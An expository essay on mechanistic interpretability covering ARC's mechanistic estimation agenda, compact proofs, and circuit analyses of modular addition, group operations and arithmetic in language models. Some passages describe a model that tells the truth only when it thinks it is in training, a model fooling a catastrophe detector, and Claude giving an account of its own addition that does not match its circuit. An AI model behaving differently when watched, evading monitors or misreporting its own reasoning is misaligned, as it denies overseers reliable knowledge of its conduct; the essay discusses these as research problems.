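Small errors usually aren't all in the same direction, so ARC looks for good estimates and gives up the guarantee. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the approach in 2022 and named it after the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

For example, a circuit might output 1 only when two gates both output 1, and each gate might do so half of the time. With no further information, the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 is one half times one half, or one quarter. An explanation could be that both gates copy the same input bit, which raises the estimate to one half. ARC has called such arguments heuristic explanations, and now mostly uses the term "mechanistic estimates".

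The approach would be most valuable for rare events. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ attempts, whereas estimating each condition separately would take about three million. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the search finds connections between the conditions.

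ARC also requires the estimate to come from the network's structure, not from extrapolating its observed outputs. Suppose there is a simple argument for expecting a network with 20-bit inputs to have an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that someone tries. A pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator should answer about 0.0001, because it has checked only a hundred of roughly a million inputs and has found no reason for the others to be similar. ARC defends this counterintuitive answer by arguing that the hundred results show only that there must be some reason for the pattern, which the estimator is supposed to find.

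ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation not much longer than the network itself, and that an estimator using this explanation would do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. This simple version has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

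An explanation of this kind could also flag a single output produced for an unusual reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. When the network from the compact proofs answers "50", the usual reason is that it attended to the 50 and copied it. If it once answered "50" while most of its attention was on 30, the answer might still be right, but the explanation of its normal accuracy wouldn't cover this case. A program could detect that without anyone understanding what either computation meant. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the more worrying example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its answers would look fine throughout training, but someone who knew the reason for them could predict that they would get worse later.

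An unusual reason may also be harmless, in which case flagging it would be a false alarm. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, an ARC staff member named false alarms among the objections that seemed most serious.

### ARC's results so far

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple layered networks with random weights, without running the networks on any input.

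A single neuron shows how this is possible. Many neurons output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions from the layer before, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve. The algorithm calculates the average value of each neuron in a layer and how the neurons vary together, then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. To be more accurate, it also tracks statistics called higher-order cumulants, which are zero for an exact bell curve and so measure how far a distribution is from one.

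For a network with a fixed number of layers, each n neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, so its advantage grows with the width. Wu and colleagues proved this for neurons that compute polynomials, and also tested ordinary networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. On those networks, the algorithms outperformed sampling over a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations.

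The gains were larger for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, taking n samples is nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in n. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1 in n to within 30 percent. It often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for the hardware.

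Random networks don't do anything useful, though, and training can create the kind of intricate dependence that the algorithm ignores. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the step that covers training to be much harder.

ARC's experience with tiny trained networks supports that expectation. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

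The smallest network in this family has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. Its weights divide the possible inputs into six regions, and in each region the answer depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can fail only when the two numbers are nearly equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

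ARC also tests whether such an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how much the explanation takes for granted about the weights. A yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way counts as one bit. For the smallest network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in the four easy regions add 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, making 40 in total. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. It judges that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, though nobody has measured the selection directly.

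| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | complete |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | incomplete |

ARC made some progress on the network with 432 parameters. One of its 16 neurons holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and others hold the largest number with one other item left out. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design, and it had no way to account for the errors in its approximations. People who took up ARC's public challenge have since described more of the neurons, largely by fitting formulas to observed activations, which doesn't count as deducing the accuracy from the weights.

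ARC writes that an estimate for this network that only matched sampling would be "a major research breakthrough". This difficulty is a problem for anyone who hopes for a complete account of a large network, including people who want an algorithm they can read. It is especially awkward for ARC, because dropping the requirement that people understand the explanation was supposed to make the problem easier.

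Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network does isn't much harder than training it, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

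### Why a zip file is not an explanation

The assumption that explanations exist is partly an assumption that trained networks have structure, and structure makes data compressible. In an example from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a table of a pendulum's positions might have thousands of entries, but an equation and a starting position reproduce them all. A list of random numbers follows no rule, so generally nothing much shorter than the list can reproduce it, and there is nothing in it to understand.

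A zip file also exploits regularities, mainly repeated strings, and unzipping it recovers the original table exactly. But unlike the zip file, the equation lets us calculate where the pendulum was at a moment missing from the table, and how a longer pendulum would swing.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude a zip file of a network's weights as an explanation because it is no easier to understand than the original. People who don't require an explanation to be understandable can't use that reason, but compact proofs and ARC's estimates each give them another. A machine that receives the zip file can only unpack it and run the network, so it gets no shorter proof and no better estimate. An explanation has to save the machine work on questions that nobody had in mind when it was written. This criterion is more exact than an appeal to understanding, and it doesn't depend on the audience.

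ARC has considered using compression to extend its results to trained networks. The compressed description would be a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights could be a random draw. It would capture what training had put into the weights, and the methods for random networks could handle the rest. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the structure that matters might then be in the scrambled weights.

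### Does this change the subject?

One objection is that the view replaces understanding with verification. A regulator with a proof that a network is 95 percent accurate knows that the network works, but not why. ARC partly agrees, since it describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

The brute-force proof best supports this objection. It gives the tightest bound and would satisfy any checker, yet it explains no more than a full trace of the network's arithmetic. But the shorter proofs do contain reasons. They give useful bounds only because the network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. They could guarantee very little about a network that worked in some other way.

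This is a good reply about explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone has understood the network. The difference matters when nobody has thought of the right question. Someone who knows how the network picks the largest number can guess that it will make errors on sequences of close numbers, while someone who can only query an estimator has to think of asking about those sequences. ARC's plan would partly make up for this by having a machine search for the kinds of input with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe.

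Trust is harder to establish for ARC's explanations, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to check that they are true. An algorithm that follows the network's training would produce the explanation, which would be accurate on average over the randomness in training. A checkable version would need extra running time in proportion to the number of parameters, so it would take a trillion times as long for a model with a trillion parameters. The argument that people can rely on a machine-checked conclusion without following the reasoning therefore applies to compact proofs, which don't yet scale, but not to the explanations that ARC hopes will scale.

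### Who chooses the property, and in whose concepts?

Gross and colleagues could state their property easily because "largest" has an exact definition and they counted every sequence equally. A hospital that wanted to prove that race doesn't affect its scans would first have to define race formally and decide which patients the proof should cover. If the definition covered only the race on the record, a network that inferred race from postcodes could still pass, however rigorous the proof.

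The same problem arises with ARC's catastrophe detector, a separate AI system that labels outputs as catastrophic or not. The detector lets ARC state a vague worry formally, but a smarter model could learn to fool it. Even an accurate estimate of how often the detector reports a catastrophe would then be useless. ARC acknowledges this and treats it as a separate problem.

Defenders can reply that only the question has to be in human concepts. An explanation can include steps that nobody can name, as long as people accept the definition of what it finally establishes. This is correct, but it concedes part of Chalmers's point, because people still need human concepts to decide what to ask.

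Christiano also hopes that explanations will improve the definitions. People can often recognise examples of a property they can't define, such as truthfulness. If an explanation identified what caused a model's reports to be truthful in those examples, developers could require the same cause in new cases without defining truth. He says ARC hasn't worked on this much recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle.

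Someone also has to decide what an explanation may take for granted. Nothing inside a language model explains why "Obama" follows "Barack", so the explanation has to assume this as a fact about the world. Matolcsi worries that "the model behaves nicely when asked" could be assumed in the same way, which could conceal deception.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's critique, ARC proposed that an explanation must cover everything the network computes and may assume only facts about outside data, preferably simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas a claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also fairly points out that much of its current agenda is more recent than the critique. The rule is sensible, but ARC has not yet tested it, and plans first to explain networks in purely computational settings, such as a Python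 interpreter, where there are no outside facts to assume.

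## What a complete algorithmic account of modular addition delivers

The four views disagree partly about questions that experiments can settle: what anyone gains from knowing a network's algorithm, whether a network has only one correct algorithm, whether current methods can find it, and whether the account still holds in new situations. Networks that do modular addition are the best cases for studying the first question, because researchers have explained few others as completely.

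### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

A network can store a position on the dial described earlier, which has p marks for addition modulo p, as two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. Turning the dial adds two angles, and the addition formulas from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the sum.

The algorithm can use several dials at once. On a dial with frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves the hand k marks, which is an angle of w = 2πk/p. For each dial, the algorithm does the following:

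1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It scores every possible answer c by how well the angle for c matches the total:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

It then adds the scores from all the dials and picks the answer with the highest total. When p is prime, the score in step 3 is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer.

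Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, so the answer should be 2. At frequency 1, 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 becomes (0.62, −0.78). Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.90 × 0.62 − 0.43 × (−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of 0.43 × 0.62 + (−0.90) × (−0.78) = 0.97, which are the coordinates of the mark for 2. The scores are as follows.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
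| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but the answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. With the second frequency added, the right answer scores 2 and the next-highest answers score 0.40.

The extra frequencies matter much more when p is 113. On any single dial, two wrong answers then score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a tiny error could put one of them first. For frequency 14, these are the answers 8 away from the right one. They score −0.99 on frequency 35, which rules them out, but the answers 16 away still score 1.96 out of 2 on the two dials together. Adding frequency 52 lowers the total for those answers, because they score −0.65 on it.

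### Finding the algorithm in a trained network

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm only after they had trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and noticed that almost everything inside it was periodic. The network stores each input number as a list of 128 values. When they took a Fourier transform of these lists across all the inputs, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the network gave these five equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next-highest answer about 2.6.

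Periodicity suggested this algorithm but didn't establish it, so the researchers checked the later steps against the formulas. The weights that turn the 512 neurons' outputs into scores for the 113 answers depend almost entirely on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. If the network uses this algorithm, the activations along each direction should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). These predictions accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the final scores.

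The other 5 percent could have contained something important. To check, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's. The test loss, which is lower when the right answer gets more probability, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This improvement has no practical value, because the network was already nearly perfect. But if the formula had left out a part of the method that the network needed, the loss should have risen.

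Their interventions on the neurons gave the same result. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Removing those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, passed the same tests. Each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

Other researchers can now run these tests without repeating the discovery. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trains networks on modular addition and subtraction posed in several made-up languages. To check what the networks have learned, it keeps only the mean and five Fourier components of the neurons' activations. The networks still solve the task with these components alone, and they don't perform well without them.

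### Watching the algorithm form

Knowing the algorithm also explained grokking, a delayed jump in the network's accuracy on pairs it wasn't trained on. For thousands of passes through the training pairs, the network got those pairs right and nearly all others wrong. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent. Judged only by its outputs, the network seemed to learn modular addition suddenly.

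Nanda and colleagues used the five key frequencies to measure what was happening in the network before the jump. Their "restricted loss" is the network's loss when they keep only these frequencies in its scores, so it measures how well the new algorithm would do by itself. Their "excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only these frequencies. If the network has memorised its answers, the removal should barely change this loss, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies.

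The two measures divide training into three phases. Until about pass 1,400, the network memorises the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely change, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, so the network is gradually coming to rely on the Fourier algorithm. In the last phase, which ends at about pass 14,000, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removes the memorised answers, and the test loss finally drops. Someone who looked only at the test loss at pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network had learned nothing general, although most of the mechanism was already there.

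This is the best evidence that an algorithm without familiar names can be useful. No everyday description of neuron 0 would have suggested what to measure. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for only after training, because they read the key frequencies off the finished network, though they mention a variant that tries all 56 frequencies. They also could not predict when the jump would come, and the measures apply only to this kind of task.

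### The step that the account left out

Step 2 multiplies cosines and sines together, but a neuron in this network only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with 0. Part of the multiplication happens in the attention mechanism, where two of the four components multiply one wave by another. Nanda and colleagues also fitted a formula to the neurons' outputs. Replacing 433 neurons with the formula raised the loss by only 3 percent, so it describes their outputs very well, but it does not explain how the neurons produce them with these two operations.

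*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives an answer for a slightly different network, which adds modulo 59. Its attention always gives the two inputs equal weight, so the neurons have to do all of the combining.

Averaging the positions of two hands on a dial gives a hand that points halfway between them, at half of the total angle (or directly opposite). The neurons therefore have to double the angle. Clipping makes this possible, because a wave with its negative half cut off contains a fainter wave of twice the frequency. It also contains other waves, which the network has to get rid of. It does so by having many neurons, each of which clips the wave at a different starting point, or phase, φ. Each neuron also feeds the answer scores through a wave whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. With infinitely many neurons, the sum over all phases would be an integral:

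∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

ReLU is the clipping operation, and the integral runs over a full turn. The other terms cancel, leaving two thirds of the score from step 3 on the right-hand side.

A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum of rectangles, one per neuron. When a, b and c are all 0, the exact integral is 0.67. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.79, and sixteen would give 0.69. In the trained network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the phases are roughly evenly spaced and the error is 3 to 5 percent.

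This explanation fit the data and also made a prediction whose failure revealed more about the network. When the two hands point in nearly opposite directions, their average is close to the centre of the dial, so all the scores should be weak. The network's scores did not weaken as predicted. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, smaller wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer's score in just those cases.

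They also used the integral to prove a limit on the error without running the network on every pair. The limit was 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency, which is informative but more than ten times the real error. As in the proofs by Gross and colleagues, the limit is loose because neighbouring errors partly cancel, and nobody has found a way to account for this with little computation.

The integral doesn't explain every network equally well. Of 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 fitted the basic pattern, in which each neuron's input and output frequencies match, and another 27 broke it in fewer than ten neurons. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds idealised networks out of cosine or square waves with random phases and proves that they add perfectly as the number of neurons grows. A network can therefore add without carefully chosen phases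 or even smooth waves, though the proof is about designed networks. In Nanda and colleagues' original network, attention does some of the multiplying, so the integral can't be applied to it unchanged. Even for this tiny task, "fully explained" needs a qualification, and researchers also dispute which description of such networks is right.

### Addition in language models

Language models are a much harder test of whether the account extends beyond small networks, because they learn to add from ordinary text, along with everything else, rather than from training on modular addition alone.

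In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number by its size and by its position on four circular dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. For example, 37 is at mark 1 on the smallest dial, 2 on the next, 7 on the next and 37 on the largest. Combining a line for size with one circle makes a helix, so they call the representation with all four circles a generalised helix.

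To test whether the models use the helix, they ran a model on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those for another number. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting only the helix's prediction of those activations raised the score by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix is therefore most of what the model uses for addition. It worked less well for multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, where nine directions picked by a standard statistical method outperformed it.

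They also roughly located each step in GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the two numbers together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate how the neurons combine two helices into one. They suspect the neurons use the same trigonometric formulas as in step 2, so the gap is in the same place as in the account of the small network.

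Periodic representations are weaker evidence than they look. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong frequencies at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. Round numbers are common, so the count rises every ten numbers. They then tested whether a simple probe could read a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer's representations. It did no better than guessing on those of an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM's period-10 signal was stronger.

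Fu and colleagues count the modular addition study among those that drew conclusions from such frequencies. The study's first clue did come from those frequencies, but its conclusion also rests on replacing and removing parts of the network, and their criticism doesn't apply to that evidence.

A representation can also be real and still suggest the wrong algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Language models represent the months as a circle, so anyone who knew about modular addition would expect the model to rotate around that circle instead.

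They established this by moving activations between prompts. When they moved the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Using the same method, they found that when the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had still computed the correct sum, here 30, in 63 percent of cases, and then failed to convert it to the right month.

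The sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers all depend on the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons there. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in the layer left it at 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the neurons in each group together represent the sum modulo that group's period.

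Feucht and colleagues also made some progress on the missing multiplication. Unlike neurons in the modular addition network, those in Llama have two sets of input weights and multiply the two results. For the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one set to read the starting point and the other to read how far to move. For plain sums, all 28 mix both numbers in both sets, which is harder to interpret. Nobody has yet explained how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

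Longer sums require carrying. A child adds the units first, but a language model usually writes the leftmost digit first, so it must compute the carry before it has written any of the digits to the right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers, and propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds down. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the quantity carried into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1.

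If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, it should make mistakes mainly when this quantity is close to a whole number. At 0.99, for instance, a small overestimate would turn a carry of 0 into 1 and make the digit too big by one. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the model's errors. They could also detect and correct some of the errors as the model wrote its answer, by comparing separate readings of the column's sum and the carry. Most of their evidence comes from probes and from maps of the final layer, which is weaker than evidence from intervening on the carry itself. Still, the account predicts which sums the model will get wrong, and this kind of test is only possible with a network that makes mistakes.

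### What the model says it did

In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer as somewhere near 92. The other works only on the last digits and uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it gives 95, but the researchers did not find it in the circuit. In the terms used earlier, Claude's explanation was behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. Claude need not have been deceptive. It learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and nothing in training forced its description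 to match the way it had learned to add.

The circuit also explains behaviour that Claude's description, a textbook account of carrying, would not lead anyone to look for. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Claude has to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 36 plus 1959, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998.

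This case is a problem for anyone who would accept an explanation because it uses familiar concepts and sounds right. But the correct account uses familiar concepts too, so the case isn't evidence against them as such. "Ends in 6" is as ordinary an idea as carrying, and a dial with ten marks just records the last digit. People write numbers in base ten, and models trained on their writing seem to have learned to use base ten too. The waves in the modular addition network have no everyday names partly because people don't add modulo 113 in everyday life.

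### How much depended on the task

The analysis succeeded partly because the problem is small. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 pairs and look at all 56 frequencies, and they still say the analysis took a great deal of manual effort. There are about 10³⁰ possible addition problems with three ten-digit numbers, so Wen and colleagues had to work from a sample of 10,000. The accounts of language models are also less complete. For example, when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons in GPT-J with values from their formulas, they kept about 75 percent of the performance they got with the real inputs.

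Known mathematics probably mattered more than the network's small size. Fourier analysis is the standard tool for anything that repeats, and the formulas in steps 2 and 3 are centuries old, so five strong frequencies were enough to suggest nearly the whole algorithm. The clipping step involved the same small network and an integral that a first-year student could check, yet nobody had recognised the integral when the original study appeared. Familiar mathematics can also mislead, as it did with the months. And we have no theory for predicting what would take the place of the five frequencies when a model classifies an email as rude or not.

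## Whether a network has one correct algorithm

The Fourier multiplication algorithm was a good explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but later the same year *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described similar networks that do the same sums differently.

Zhong and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight. Both networks place the numbers around circles, and both add correctly. The first uses the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which the researchers call the "clock" because it adds angles. The second averages the two points on the circle and computes the answer from that average, which usually lies inside the circle. They call this the "pizza" because the averages for each possible answer fall in their own pair of opposite slices.

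### Telling the clock from the pizza

The difference between the two methods follows from school trigonometry. With w again as the angle for a step of 1, the coordinates of the points for a and b add up to

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)
sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

so their average is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the large brackets is a point on the circle at half the total angle, and it depends only on the sum. The factor in front sets how far the average is from the centre, and it depends only on the difference between a and b. The network still has to double the half-angle. It can do this roughly by using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and Yip and colleagues' integral describes the doubling more exactly. But doubling the angle doesn't remove the factor in front, so the two methods score a possible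 answer c differently:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

On an ordinary clock face with 12 marks, these are the scores for the right answer in four sums that all make 8.

| Sum | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The marks for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the dial. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives the same result for both pairs, although one sums to 8 and the other to 10. With 59 marks, no two are exactly opposite, but the score for the most nearly opposite pairs falls to about 3 percent of its full strength. The network compensates mainly by using several dials, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one dial are usually not nearly opposite on another.

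Zhong and colleagues used this weakness as a test. When they kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 33 percent, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between a and b. With the circles separated, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75 percent. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have thought 75 percent was a reasonable match and attributed the rest to noise.

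A second test nudges the points for a and b slightly and compares the effects. The pizza method uses only the average of the two points, so nudging either one in the same way should have the same effect. The effects should generally differ in the clock method, because it multiplies each number's coordinates by the other's. On a scale where 100 percent means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99 percent and the one with ordinary attention scored 33 percent.

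Small design choices can determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with attention that ranged in small steps from fixed to ordinary. Along this range, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and in wider networks the change came closer to ordinary attention. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had clean circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. A network can fail this strict test just because its main directions mix two frequencies, so networks without clean circles aren't necessarily doing anything unusual. Zhong and colleagues left them mostly unexplained.

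### Representations and cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for an account that would cover more tasks than addition, so they studied groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every member has another that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, combined by doing one shuffle after the other.

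Mathematicians can represent a group by giving each member a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use this as follows:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into their matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices to get the matrix for a and b combined.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, called the trace, is highest when c is right.

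For modular addition the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ, so step 3 gives twice the clock's score, and the clock is a special case of the method.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network for five-card shuffles, two representations were enough to predict 85 percent of the variation in the scores for the 120 possible answers. One records only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with this prediction, the loss fell by 70 percent. Other networks used different representations, so the researchers concluded that networks share the general method but differ more or less arbitrarily in its details.

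In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task and concluded that the networks multiply matrices only in the trivial odd-or-even case. In their account, the networks use cosets instead. The shuffles that leave the top card in place form a smaller group inside the full one. Combining each of them with the same further shuffle gives a coset, such as the set of all shuffles that bring the bottom card to the top.

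One of their examples shows how a neuron can detect this. Suppose the first shuffle moves the bottom card to some position, and the second shuffle takes the card in some position to the top. Together they bring the bottom card to the top only if the two positions are the same. The neuron adds one number for each shuffle:

| Position | 1 (top) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the bottom card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
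| Second shuffle takes the card here to the top | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero only when the positions match. If the first shuffle moves the bottom card to position 5 and the second takes the card in position 2 to the top, the total is 6 and the neuron fires. If those positions are swapped, the total is −6, which the neuron replaces with 0, so a second neuron, with the signs reversed, fires instead. One of the two therefore fires whenever the bottom card has not gone to the top. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing position, the network can identify the combined shuffle by elimination.

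Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on shuffles of five or six cards, and the great majority of neurons had almost the same value throughout each coset. In the five-card networks, they then replaced the clipping of negative totals with the absolute value, which lets one neuron do what otherwise takes two. The networks had never trained with this operation, but their average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The coset account predicts an improvement, and Stander and colleagues don't think the matrix account does. They also proved that the scores would follow the traces even in a network that only counted shared cosets, so most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account.

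Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of points. For four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each shuffle sends a chosen point to some point in the set, and a neuron's input from that shuffle is the resulting point's position along a fixed direction. This input is therefore a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It is also constant on cosets, because shuffles that send the chosen point to the same place give the same input. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form.

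This also explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The smallest suitable set has 5 points for the first representation and 10 for the second. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, including each point paired with itself, so the first representation needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

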